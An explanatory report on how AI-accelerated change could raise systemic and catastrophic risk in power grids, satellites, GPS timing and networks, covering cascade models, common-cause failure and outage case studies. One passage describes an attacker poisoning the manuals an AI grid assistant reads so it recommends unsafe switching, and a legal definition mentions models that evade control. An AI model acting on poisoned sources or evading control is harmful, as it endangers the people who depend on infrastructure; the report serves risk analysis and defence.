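# Catastrophic and systemic risk from AI-driven change in cyber, space and geospatial infrastructure

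## The systems, the terms and the kinds of evidence

Systemic and catastrophic risk in cyber, space and geospatial infrastructure is the possibility that a failure in computer networks, satellites or location services grows large enough to seriously harm a whole society. Researchers have studied parts of this problem for decades, under headings such as industrial accidents, computer security and disaster planning. They have a reason to study the parts together because AI systems now do some of the work of attacking, repairing, running and enlarging this infrastructure. AI-accelerated change is change in infrastructure, or in attacks on it, that happens faster because AI does or drives part of the work. No such change has yet caused a catastrophe, so estimates of how likely one is have to rely on other evidence.

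### One clock and its users

Navigation satellites are one example of how the systems connect. Each Global Positioning System (GPS) satellite carries several atomic clocks and broadcasts their time. A receiver decodes the signal and sets its own clock to within about 100 billionths of a second, so its owner does not need to buy an atomic clock. Many operators of critical infrastructure use GPS to get accurate time. Critical infrastructure means power, water, communications, transport, finance and other systems whose loss would seriously harm a society.

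Route Fifty's *The serious side of GPS, where timing is everything* (2013) lists some uses of GPS timing from a review by the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of the US Congress. Mobile phone networks use it to synchronise the handoff of calls between masts. Power companies use it to take frequent, exactly timed measurements of the grid's state, and banks and exchanges use it to time-stamp each transaction. According to *GPS Applications*, a US government page, some wireless services cannot operate without GPS.

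The grid's timing needs are the easiest to put in numbers. Alternating current in North America completes 60 cycles a second, so each 360-degree cycle takes about 16.7 thousandths of a second. Monitors called phasor measurement units record where in the cycle the current is at distant points, and operators compare the readings. A table of timing requirements on the website of the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) lists the accuracy these monitors need as a tenth of a degree, which works out at 4.6 millionths of a second. Devices that locate a break in a line need accuracy of about one millionth of a second, because a pulse on the line moves at nearly the speed of light and covers some 300 metres in that time. Scheduling power sales requires accuracy of only half a second. A growing timing error would therefore disrupt some grid functions long before others.

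This chain involves three kinds of system: space, geospatial and cyber. The space system consists of satellites and the ground stations that control them, which armed forces, civilian agencies and companies run for navigation, communication and imaging. GPS belongs to the US Defense Department and was never meant as a consumer service (GCN 2013). GPS and its European Union equivalent, Galileo, are global navigation satellite systems (GNSS). Geospatial systems produce or use information about location. They include GNSS, satellite imagery, and the digital maps that companies and national mapping agencies maintain. The cyber system consists of the computers and networks, mostly in private hands, that carry and process data. It includes operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and valves.

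The satellites in turn depend on electricity and data links on the ground, because ground stations need both to send them regular clock corrections.

### Four ways to depend on something else

Engineers call it a dependency when one infrastructure relies on another, and an interdependency when each relies on the other. Both definitions come from *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001), which also sorts the links into four classes. *Critical Infrastructure Logical Dependencies* (Petit and Lewis, 2015) gives both definitions, and Penn State World Campus reprints the 2001 paper's definitions and examples for a course on health care systems.

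A physical interdependency exists when each infrastructure needs a material product of the other, as a railway and a coal-fired power station do. A cyber interdependency exists when the state of an infrastructure depends on information that arrives over a network. Grid operators, for example, control the grid through computerised systems. A geographic interdependency exists when infrastructures share a location, like a power line and a fibre-optic cable that hang under the same bridge. Logical interdependency covers all other links, usually those that run through human decisions. For example, when petrol is cheap, more people drive on holiday and highway traffic increases.

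The word "interdependency" fits the geographic class badly. Neither the power line nor the cable depends on the other, but both can fail at once because they share a bridge. This closely resembles what engineers call common-cause failure, in which parts meant to back each other up fail at the same time through something they share. The satellite clock belongs to the cyber class because the link carries information, but much of its danger also comes from being shared. A bank may keep two data centres in two cities, each ready to take over from the other, and set the clocks of both by GPS, so one GPS fault could disrupt both. Rinaldi and his colleagues allowed for such cases when they wrote that their classes are not mutually exclusive.

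### Tight coupling, and a dispute about it

How far a failure travels along these links depends on how much slack they contain. The sociologist Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, made this point central to the study of accidents. Perrow calls a system tightly coupled when it has so little slack that a failure in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. His later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, lists the features of tight coupling: the process cannot be delayed, its steps have a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little to spare in supplies, equipment or staff.

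Perrow's "normal" accidents require interactive complexity as well as tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. A dam is tightly coupled but easy to understand, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone else can take an absent teacher's class. Three Mile Island had both properties. Four things failed there, three of which had failed before, and the staff could easily have handled any one of them. Together they produced misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Perrow concluded that systems with both properties will eventually have such accidents, however hard people try to prevent them, although the accidents may be very rare.

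Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, replied that some organisations work for years under tight coupling and severe time pressure with almost no errors. They studied grid management at the Californian utility Pacific Gas & Electric, air traffic control, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, where crews are young and half the officers leave every year.

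Both sides may have misjudged the systems they argued about. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues, against the high reliability researchers, that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors, limited what passes between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. The paper also disagrees with Perrow, who classed space missions and commercial aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, the kind of system he considered most prone to accidents. It says that spacecraft designers favour conservative, loosely coupled designs and that commercial aircraft have a remarkably low accident rate.

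On this view, which seems right, coupling is a property of a particular design and not of an industry. Engineers can add slack to a power grid or a satellite network, and operators can remove it, typically to save money. Whether AI makes a large failure more likely therefore depends in part on whether it removes slack from these systems faster than people add it.

### What counts as systemic, and what as catastrophic

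Systemic risk is the risk that a local failure spreads through connections and disables a whole system. A cascade is a sequence of failures in which each one causes the next. Lewis and Petit, in a paper on disaster risk, warn that cascades can spread across jurisdictions as well as sectors. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm above a stated, very high threshold.

Catastrophes and systemic failures can occur separately. The 1984 gas leak at a single Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people by Perrow's figures. If a card-payment network stopped across a continent for an hour, the failure would be systemic but might kill nobody. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge observes that work on global catastrophe has made only limited connections to systemic risk, and that researchers who study systemic risk rarely consider worst cases.

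Lawmakers have set very different thresholds. The definitions below come from the European Commission's *Article 3*, which gives the official text of the EU AI Act's definitions; AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the state's law on advanced AI models in a public archive of AI legislation; and the U.S. Code, which contains the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022.

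| Law | Term | How large the harm must be | What must cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | A "significant impact" on the EU market; no number | The capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose AI models |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from one incident | A frontier model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades control |
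| US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | Global catastrophic risk | Significant harm or setback to human civilization "at the global scale"; no number | Any event or incident |

The EU AI Act's definition of "systemic risk" differs from the others. Engineers use the term to mean a failure that spreads from one part of a system to another. The Act's definition starts from what a model can do and how widely people use it. It comes closest to the engineering sense where it requires that effects can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the businesses that build on the model.

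Suppose that an AI tool writes a faulty update for grid software, an engineer approves it, and 60 people die in the blackout. The toll exceeds California's death threshold, but on a plain reading the case still falls outside the state's definition, because a bad update is not help with a weapon, a cyberattack, a crime or an escape from control. It also falls far short of harm to civilization at the global scale. But the federal Act has a second, wider term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", which covers threats that may cause the systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure, even if the damage is not worldwide. The collapse of one country's grid might meet that definition but not the one in the table. People who agree on the facts of a possible failure may therefore disagree about whether it would be catastrophic, unless they specify the threshold.

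### Risk and deep uncertainty

The European Commission's page also defines risk in the ordinary way, as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. This definition works well where failures are common enough to count. A utility that owns 1,000 transformers and has decades of service records may expect about five to fail in a year, and it can multiply five by the price of a replacement to estimate its yearly replacement cost.

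Deep uncertainty is a situation in which experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. Suppose one group of analysts puts the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar infrastructure failure at 1 in 100, while another, with a different idea of how failures spread, puts it at 1 in 100,000. The expected loss is $10 billion a year using the first estimate and $10 million using the second. The average is about $5 billion, roughly half the higher figure, so the lower estimate barely affects it. There is no set of past trillion-dollar failures against which to check the estimates, and the two groups may also disagree about how to weigh a death against a month without banking. Analysts can still calculate an expected loss, but the result does not resolve either disagreement.

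### Four routes

AI can change these systems by making attacks faster. Every large body of software contains flaws, and defenders track the time to exploit, which is the time from a flaw's public disclosure to its first known use in an attack. A zero-day is a flaw that someone exploits before the software's maker has a fix. If AI finds flaws and writes attacks more quickly, defenders have less time to respond, or none. In the opening findings of SB 53, as copied in AGORA, California's legislature lists AI-enabled hacking among the possible sources of catastrophic risk.

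Repair also gets faster, because software owners can use tools that find flaws. But every repair changes a live system, some changes are faulty, and a supplier can send the same faulty change to a great many machines at once. More repairs therefore mean fewer open flaws but more opportunities for this kind of accident, and it is not obvious in advance which effect will matter more.

Operators can also let AI control equipment, for example to operate grid switches or manoeuvre satellites. Perrow described a dilemma in which tight coupling calls for fast decisions from a centre that sees the whole system, while complex interactions call for decisions by the people close to the equipment, because only they can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. An automatic controller is fast enough for a tightly coupled system, but it may act before the people on the spot understand what is happening.

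Finally, AI needs infrastructure of its own. Data centres draw power from the grid and add traffic to networks, and demand for communication and imagery puts more satellites into orbit. This growth can use up spare capacity even without a malfunction or an attack. It can also make systems interdependent in the strict sense, as when a grid operator relies on an AI service that runs in a data centre on the same grid.

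### Why the evidence is indirect

A catastrophe that has never happened has no frequency to measure, and its absence is hard to interpret. Perrow reports that after Bhopal, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None became a second Bhopal, because the other conditions, such as the wind, a crowd nearby and a lack of warning, did not coincide. Leveson and colleagues see the same ambiguity in the political scientist Scott Sagan's history of near-misses with nuclear weapons, which a reader can take as proof of luck or of sound defences. Some weak points in infrastructure are also hidden. *System and Sector Interdependencies*, a handbook chapter, cites a US commission's 1997 warning that interdependencies may go unrecognised until a major failure occurs. Most recorded outages also date from before AI did much of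 the work in these systems.

The remaining evidence is of several kinds. Mathematical models show how failures spread through networks with an assumed structure. Reports on large outages describe real cascades, mostly from causes other than AI. Controlled tests measure what AI systems can attack or repair, often on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attack and defence. Records of live networks, orbits and satellite signals show how quickly conditions are changing. Surveys show how far operators have adopted AI, and grid data show how much power it draws. Scenario studies describe how a disruption could lead to disaster, usually without estimating the probability. Analysts estimate probabilities and losses by extrapolating from smaller events or by asking experts.

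## Mathematical models of how failures spread

The simplest model of a cascade is a branching process, in which each failure causes some number of further failures. The cascade ends when a generation of failures causes no more. The main parameter is r, the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. One initial failure leads on average to r failures in the next generation, r² in the one after, and so on. If r is below 1, the expected total number of failures, including the first, is 1 + r + r² + ... = 1/(1 − r).

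The total grows slowly at first, then very fast as r approaches 1. It is 5 when r is 0.8, 10 when r is 0.9 and 20 when r is 0.95, so each doubling takes a smaller increase in r. When r is 1, each failure causes one more on average. Every cascade still ends eventually, but the sizes follow a power law. The chance of at least n failures falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so a cascade 100 times larger is only about ten times rarer. When r is above 1, a cascade may continue until nothing is left to fail.

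### Measuring r on a power grid

Power companies log the time of every line outage, which lets engineers estimate r. In *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, Dobson and Carreras (2010) studied 8,864 outages that a North American utility recorded over ten years. They counted an outage as the start of a new cascade if it came more than an hour after the previous one, and as the start of a new generation within a cascade if it came more than a minute after. The 5,227 cascades they identified began with 6,254 initial outages. The next generation contained 1,143 outages, or 0.18 for each initial one, and the generation after that contained 434, or 0.38 for each of the 1,143. The ratio rose further in later generations and levelled off at about 0.75.

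Most of the cascades stopped almost at once, so the average r was only 0.29, or about 1.4 outages in total for each initial one. But this average understates the danger late in a cascade, because a weakened grid is easier to weaken further. At that stage r is 0.75, and each outage leads to four on average, counting itself.

When Dobson and Carreras put the rising values into a branching model, the distribution of cascade sizes matched the utility's record well. Because the values came from that same record, the match supports the form of the model but does not test its forecasts. They also calculated that reducing r in the early generations prevents more large cascades than the same reduction later. Their data are counts of lost lines, and most short cascades of this kind leave no customer without power.

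Cascading matters most for rare, large events. *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) reports that cascading roughly doubles the chance that an incident takes out more than one line, but multiplies the chance of more than five by about ten. Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, fitted a curve to 14 years of outages and calculated that 0.4% of cascades last ten or more generations without storms, compared with 3.7% with them. A grid therefore has no single r, and a value from a calm year may be much too low for a stormy day.

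A power law in blackout sizes does not prove that r is close to 1. Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, instead attribute the power law to city sizes, which follow a similar law. When a failure splits the grid into islands, the number of customers who lose power depends mostly on the size of the largest city in the affected island.

### Load that moves elsewhere

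A branching model counts failures but doesn't explain why one leads to another. On many networks, failures spread because the remaining parts take on the work of the failed part. *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, by Motter and Lai, models this simply. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of power or data along the shortest route between them, and a node's load is the number of these routes that pass through it. Each node's capacity is (1 + α) times its normal load, so if α is 0.2, a node that normally carries 1,000 units can carry 1,200. The parameter α measures the slack that Perrow wrote about.

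Motter and Lai start the cascade by removing one node. The traffic that used it moves to the next-shortest routes, which raises the load on some other nodes. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity fails, the traffic moves again, and the process repeats until every remaining node can carry its load.

Motter and Lai tried this on networks of about 5,000 nodes in which a few nodes had very many links, as on the internet. With α at 0.2, removing the busiest node disconnected more than 3,000 others. Removing a random node usually did little, because most nodes carry little traffic. But when they gave every node three links, no cascade occurred even with α as low as 0.05. How evenly a network spreads its traffic can therefore matter more than how much spare capacity it has. On a map of the western US power grid, the loss of one high-load node cut the largest connected part to less than half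 its size, even when every node could carry twice its normal load.

The next failure may also be far from the last one. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) applies the same rule to lines instead of nodes, and in its example the lines that overload are far from the one that broke. An operator who watches only the area around a fault could miss these overloads.

### Networks that need each other

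*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models interdependency in the strict sense, where neither of two linked nodes works without the other. In its example, each station in a power network supplies one computer in a communication network, and that computer controls the station. To keep working, a node must also belong to the main cluster of its own network, the one large group of nodes that are still connected to one another.

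If some power stations fail at random, their computers stop too. Other stations that lose their connection to the main cluster also fail, along with their computers. These losses break up the communication network further, and the computers cut off from its main cluster fail, along with their stations. Failures pass back and forth until both networks have the same set of working nodes or none are left.

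Let k be the average number of links per node within each network, and p the fraction of nodes that survive the initial damage. If the links are random, a single network keeps a main cluster as long as p is above 1/k, while the coupled pair needs p above about 2.455/k. For k = 4, these thresholds are 25% and 61% of nodes.

The pair also collapses more suddenly. Let P be the fraction of all nodes that still work at the end. In a single random network, P = p(1 − e^(−kP)), where the bracketed part is the chance that a surviving node is connected to the main cluster. In the pair, a node needs that connection in both networks, so P = p(1 − e^(−kP))². When P is small, the right-hand side is close to pkP for the single network but to pk²P² for the pair. Because P² is then much smaller than P, a small main cluster can sustain itself in a single network but not in a pair.

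As damage to a single network increases, its main cluster shrinks gradually to nothing. In the interdependent pair with k = 4, if 65% of the nodes survive the initial damage, 46% still work after the cascade. If 61.4% survive, 32% still work, and if 61% survive, none do. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) treats this abrupt collapse as the distinguishing feature of interdependent networks.

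Nodes with many links help a single network hold together after random damage. They help less in the coupled model, because a well-connected power station may depend on a computer with only one or two links.

But connections between networks can be useful if they let one network take some of the other's load. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) studied this with a sandpile model in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*. Grains of sand, which represent load, fall on random nodes. A node that reaches its capacity topples and passes one grain to each neighbour, which may topple in turn. In a single network of this kind, r equals 1, which produces the power law described above.

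Brummitt and colleagues joined two networks of 2,000 nodes each. When they raised the share of nodes with a link to the other network from 0.1% to about 7.5%, the chance of a cascade that toppled more than half of one network fell by about 70%, because the other network absorbed the excess load. With still more links the chance rose again, because cascades arrived more easily from the other network and each link added load to the system.

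The largest cascades across the whole system grew as the number of links increased, so the best number for one network was not the best for both together. When one network had more capacity than the other, the optimal level of linking was about 30% for that network and 5% for the other. An owner who adds links to protect one grid may therefore increase the risk to neighbouring grids, and would have little reason to stop.

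### What changes when the models include physics

Electricity divides among all the available paths, not just the shortest, according to the laws of Ohm and Kirchhoff. When a substation fails, its power may therefore move to lines far from it. Purely topological models, which represent a grid only as a map of nodes and links, leave this out.

In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) compared two map-based measures of grid damage with the size of the blackout in a simulation of power flows, in which overloaded lines switch off. They used 40 areas of the eastern North American grid and a standard test network, and removed up to ten nodes from each, sometimes at random and sometimes by choosing important ones.

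By all the measures, targeted attacks generally did more damage than random failures, but the measures often gave conflicting results for particular cases. The correlation between lost connections to generators and blackout size was 0.48 overall and only 0.21 for random failures, and many disturbances that cut less than 10% of these connections caused very large blackouts.

Which attacks were worst also depended on the measure. Attacks on the nodes with the most links caused the greatest loss of connections, but attacks on the nodes that carried the most power caused the largest blackouts. Removing ten of those blacked out 72% of the load on average, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 5% for the ten that carried the least power. According to an earlier map-based study, which drew attention from the press and government, attacks on lightly loaded nodes could do disproportionate damage,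 so a utility that relied on that study might have protected the wrong substations.

Modelling the physics of a power grid can even reverse the conclusion that interdependency makes failures worse. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) coupled a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid to a communication network and made 5% of the nodes fail. Under the rules of Buldyrev and colleagues, more coupling always made the damage worse. They then let the communication network do its usual job of sending readings to a control centre and carrying back orders to reduce supply or demand before lines overload. In this version, more coupling reduced the damage, even when power cuts disabled some communication nodes. Coupling did harm only when the loss of a communication node immediately shut down the power equipment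 at the same place, which good engineering practice tries to prevent.

Without any coupling, the Polish grid was much more fragile in the more realistic power-flow model than in a simple contagion model, although it declined gradually, with no sharp threshold. Still, the comparison gives a useful test for any new link, including one to an AI controller. If the grid can keep running without the controller, for instance under manual control or with fixed settings, the link is more likely to reduce cascades. If equipment stops whenever the controller does, the system looks more like the model of Buldyrev and colleagues.

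*Data-Calibrated Climate Outage Stress Testing for Joint Power-Communication Networks* (2026) suggests that spread between networks may matter less than the initial damage. Its simulation sets the initial damage from records of real outages, and all four scenarios settled within three steps. Spreading failures added 18 to 25 power and communication facilities to the 68 to 158 initially damaged. However, the scenarios are climate disasters, so the results give little evidence about an attacker who chooses targets to start a cascade.

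### Backups that fail together

In a common-cause failure, several parts fail from a shared cause rather than one bringing down another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes this from failures that spread and notes that correlation alone does not demonstrate a cascade. The distinction matters because barriers between two systems may stop a cascade but do not remove a flaw that both already contain.

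Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* says that the nuclear industry led the development of methods for dealing with common cause failures. The beta-factor model, one of the simplest, assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from a shared cause that disables the whole group, and that the rest are independent.

Suppose two backups each fail with probability 0.01. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.0001. If β, the fraction of failures that come from a shared cause, is 0.1, the shared cause disables both with probability 0.001. Both fail independently with probability 0.009², or about 0.00008, so the total is about 0.0011, roughly 11 times what it would be if all failures were independent. Adding a third backup would cut the probability to one in a million if failures were independent, but with β at 0.1 it stays at about 0.001.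 Once there are two backups, removing something they share therefore helps more than adding a third.

Nuclear engineers look for such links by grouping similar components. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, considers whether components share the same mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Organisations that use the same AI model or cloud service would form such a group.

Suppose that 100 utilities each use an AI controller that fails on 1% of days, so that on average one controller fails per day. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is less than one in a million. If a tenth of each controller's failures instead come from a fault in a model that all the utilities use, all 100 fail together on one day in 1,000, or about once every three years. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so it would not reveal the risk of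 simultaneous failure. The example overstates the danger in one respect, because some utilities would probably have different versions or settings that avoid the fault.

Buying AI models from different suppliers may reduce risk less than expected, because different models can fail together. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) distinguishes these correlated failures from the failure of one widely used model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) provides some evidence of correlation between models. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 568 forecasting questions, and the correlation between their errors was 0.74 to 0.82. Agents that use the same model can also be far from independent. In a simulated prediction market in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten such agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

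These correlations are a reason to test whether two AI systems fail in the same situations before using one as a backup for the other. They are not estimates of β for a power grid, because forecasting differs from controlling equipment and newer models may make different mistakes. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adds that two models which both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will seem to depend on each other even if they do not.

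Operators may nevertheless have good reasons to choose the same system. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 result that a shared decision rule can seem best to each of its users while its correlated failures make society worse off. If one AI model is slightly more accurate than its rivals, each utility gains by choosing it but bears only part of the harm when they all fail together.

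### Where AI enters the models

AI could raise or lower each of four quantities in these models: the rate of initial failures, the value of r, the shared fraction β, and the time it takes to contain a failure. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2026), a related review by researchers at the Australian science agency CSIRO, examines how AI adds to the abilities of attackers and defenders, how compromised data and models enter infrastructure, how failures spread, who remains in control, and whether organisations can respond.

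| Quantity | How AI could increase the risk | How AI could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of initial failures | Attackers find flaws faster, and automated repairs introduce new faults | Defenders find and fix flaws before attackers use them |
| r | Automated systems act on one another's errors, and growing demand uses up spare capacity | Controllers move or reduce load before equipment fails |
| β | Many operators depend on one model, cloud or update | Cheaper programming lets operators build backups that differ from one another |
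| Time to contain a failure | Staff trust a wrong recommendation, or cannot keep up with a fast controller | Software detects a fault and isolates it in seconds |

One event can change several of these quantities at once. Thapa and colleagues imagine a grid operator whose AI assistant reads manuals and incident reports. An attacker alters one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. An operator under time pressure accepts it, which is the initial failure. Other tools then reuse the false information, which raises r, and staff take longer to find the cause.

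The effects can also offset one another. Suppose a system has 100 initial failures a year and r is 0.8, for a total of 500 failures. If AI doubles the number of initial failures but better control lowers r to 0.5, the total falls to 400. If AI halves the number of initial failures but tighter connections raise r to 0.95, the total rises to 1,000, and large cascades become far more common. A fall in the number of initial failures is therefore weak evidence that a system has become safer.

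The value of r depends on how fast faults spread and how fast they are isolated. Suppose a fault causes a new fault every ten minutes on average until someone isolates it. If isolation takes eight minutes, r is 0.8. If AI cuts this to four minutes, r falls to 0.4. If an AI-driven attack instead spreads twice as fast and isolation still takes eight minutes, r rises to 1.6, and the cascade may not stop by itself. If attack and defence both become twice as fast, r stays at 0.8, but the cascade ends in half the time. The system is then more tightly coupled, because a person who could once have stepped in may now be too late.

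Theory identifies these quantities and shows how they combine, but it doesn't give their present values. Dobson calculates that engineers need about 1,000 cascades to estimate the chance of a large one to within a factor of 1.5. The utility he studied had about 480 cascades a year, so collecting that many would take around two years. (His paper gives 1.3 years, apparently because it counts outages instead of cascades.) If AI changes r within months, the estimate will be out of date before it is finished. Dobson suggests that the same method could work for other infrastructure. To apply it to a failure that spreads from a cloud provider to a grid and then to a satellite operator, someone would first have to combine the logs of all three.

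## Case reports of large outages

After a large outage, the operator or a public authority usually reconstructs from logs and interviews how it started, spread and ended. Such a report can prove that a small fault can disable a large system, which a mathematical model alone cannot do. These reports are poor evidence of how often this happens, because people investigate dramatic failures in detail and seldom write up faults that stopped spreading early.

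### One supplier, many customers

Viasat, an American company, sells internet access through a satellite called KA-SAT. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers entered the network through a misconfigured remote-access gateway. According to Viasat, they reached the computers that manage customers' modems and sent legitimate commands to tens of thousands of modems at once. The commands overwrote part of each modem's memory, so the modems could no longer connect, although the satellite kept working.

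The attack was probably aimed at Ukraine, and the EU, the UK and the US blamed Russia. But the same satellite also served customers in other countries. The German manufacturer Enercon lost remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe, with a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts. The turbines kept generating because their own controllers could run them without the satellite link. This kind of link also did little harm in the simulations by Korkali and colleagues. The damage stayed within one mostly residential part of the KA-SAT network. Repair was slow because many modems had to be physically replaced. Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 new ones by the end of March.

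A faulty update, not an attack, caused the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike's security software runs in the core of Windows, and that day the company sent its customers a small file of new detection rules. The rules referred to 21 pieces of data, but the software supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike's tests had not caught the mismatch because earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st item.

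CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, on Microsoft's estimate, about 8.5 million computers had crashed. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the crashes disrupted airlines, hospitals and broadcasters. Many of the computers crashed again at every restart, so staff had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. About 99% were working again after ten days. The fault did not spread from one computer to another, so this was a common-cause failure and hardly a cascade.

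### Faster than the operators

The blackout that hit mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was a cascading failure, which an expert panel of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, traced to excessive voltage. In the half hour before the collapse, power on the grid began to swing back and forth. Operators calmed the swings by connecting more lines and reducing exports to France, but these steps also raised the voltage. Shortly before 12:33, some power plants disconnected, several of them to prevent damage from the high voltage. This raised the voltage further, and more plants disconnected.

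The Iberian grid went from the first large disconnection to total collapse in under half a minute, too fast for anyone to intervene. Automatic protection cut the lines to France, which kept the failure from spreading to the rest of Europe. Operators restored the grid in stages, using electricity from France and Morocco and hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power. The Portuguese transmission grid was back around midnight and the Spanish one at about four in the morning.

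A conflict between two automated processes caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, on 19 and 20 October 2025. According to a report AWS published soon afterwards, several copies of one program, running as backups for each other, kept the list of network addresses for a database service in northern Virginia. One copy ran late and wrote an old list over a newer one. Another copy, which had just installed the newer list, then deleted the old list as part of its normal clean-up. This left the service with no address, so other programs could not find it.

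The automation could not repair the empty record, so engineers did it by hand in just under three hours. The system that starts new virtual servers depended on the database, and it came back with a backlog that it could not clear until engineers limited incoming requests and restarted parts of the system. Full recovery took about 14 hours. The programs involved were conventional automation, not AI. Each followed its instructions, but together they produced a state that neither could undo. Faster or more numerous automatic controllers would create more chances for such conflicts, unless their designers also made them check one another's work.

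### Microsoft's overloaded gateways

Microsoft's email and office services failed worldwide on 12 November 2026. The failure spread much as in Motter and Lai's model, with working gateway servers, which pass users' traffic to the services behind them, taking on the load of failed ones. Microsoft had changed the code on these servers in July. Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026) describes a flaw in the change that, under certain traffic, made processes inside a server block one another until the server stopped responding. The flaw was worst on new machines with many processor cores, but Microsoft had tested mainly on older, less powerful ones. The flaw caused no noticeable trouble for more than three months.

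Two events that would normally have been harmless then exposed it. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service for an unrelated reason, which meant about 16% more load for each remaining server if the load was spread evenly. Microsoft's Teams service had also moved its traffic back to the gateway that serves email some 15 hours before the outage. When servers began to fail, the system automatically sent their traffic to healthy ones, which failed in turn. A mechanism that should have confined the failures to one group of servers did not work, and at the worst point more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

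The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Reversing the code change was not enough, so engineers disconnected servers in batches, repaired them and restarted them. In Britain the failure affected hundreds of hospitals, doctors' practices and community services. Some cancelled operations, and some staff went back to paper records. The consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated the total loss at about $7 billion. Microsoft queued the delayed email and lost none of it. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that the company now plans smaller failure zones and separate blocks of gateway capacity, changes that loosen the coupling, in Perrow's terms.

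### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, halted departures across the country. Its controllers receive radar and radio signals over a network that the defence contractor L3Harris owns and operates. L3Harris was replacing old copper lines with fibre-optic ones and installing new routers. The trouble began at a site whose copper line was due to go out of service.

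FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes the preliminary account that Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, gave Congress on 1 December. On 21 October, an L3Harris technician tried and failed to install a router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The technician returned on 13 November, unaware that a fault in the main fibre-optic line was keeping the router from configuring itself properly. He forced the installation through, which set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line that then spread through the network.

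IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt* reports that when the El Dorado router came on, equipment at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, also began to flood the network. L3Harris had replaced the equipment there about three weeks earlier.

According to FAA figures in MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, the network received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Modern equipment could probably have handled this load, but the older devices became unstable. Radio and radar feeds became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that control high-altitude traffic, and the problem also affected several facilities that guide aircraft near airports.

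The FAA stopped only departures, with exceptions for critical flights. Some early coverage overstated this, including CityNews' *Could everything be broken?* (2026), which described an order for every plane in the country to land immediately. About 3,500 aircraft were already in the air, and all landed safely because some radio frequencies and radar feeds still worked.

L3Harris stabilised the network by blocking both sites. The FAA also switched off the broadcasting function on the other new routers as a precaution. The FAA said there were about 60 of these routers, while Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said there were 69, according to AVweb's *Data Surge Linked to Nationwide FAA Outage*.

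#### Times and cancellations

Reports of how long the FAA's order lasted range from four hours to nearly five. The FAA issued it at 3:54 pm Eastern time and lifted it at 8:15 pm, 4 hours and 21 minutes later. Counting from the start of the technical trouble, at around 3:30 pm, gives about 4 hours and 45 minutes, which is close to the longer figures.

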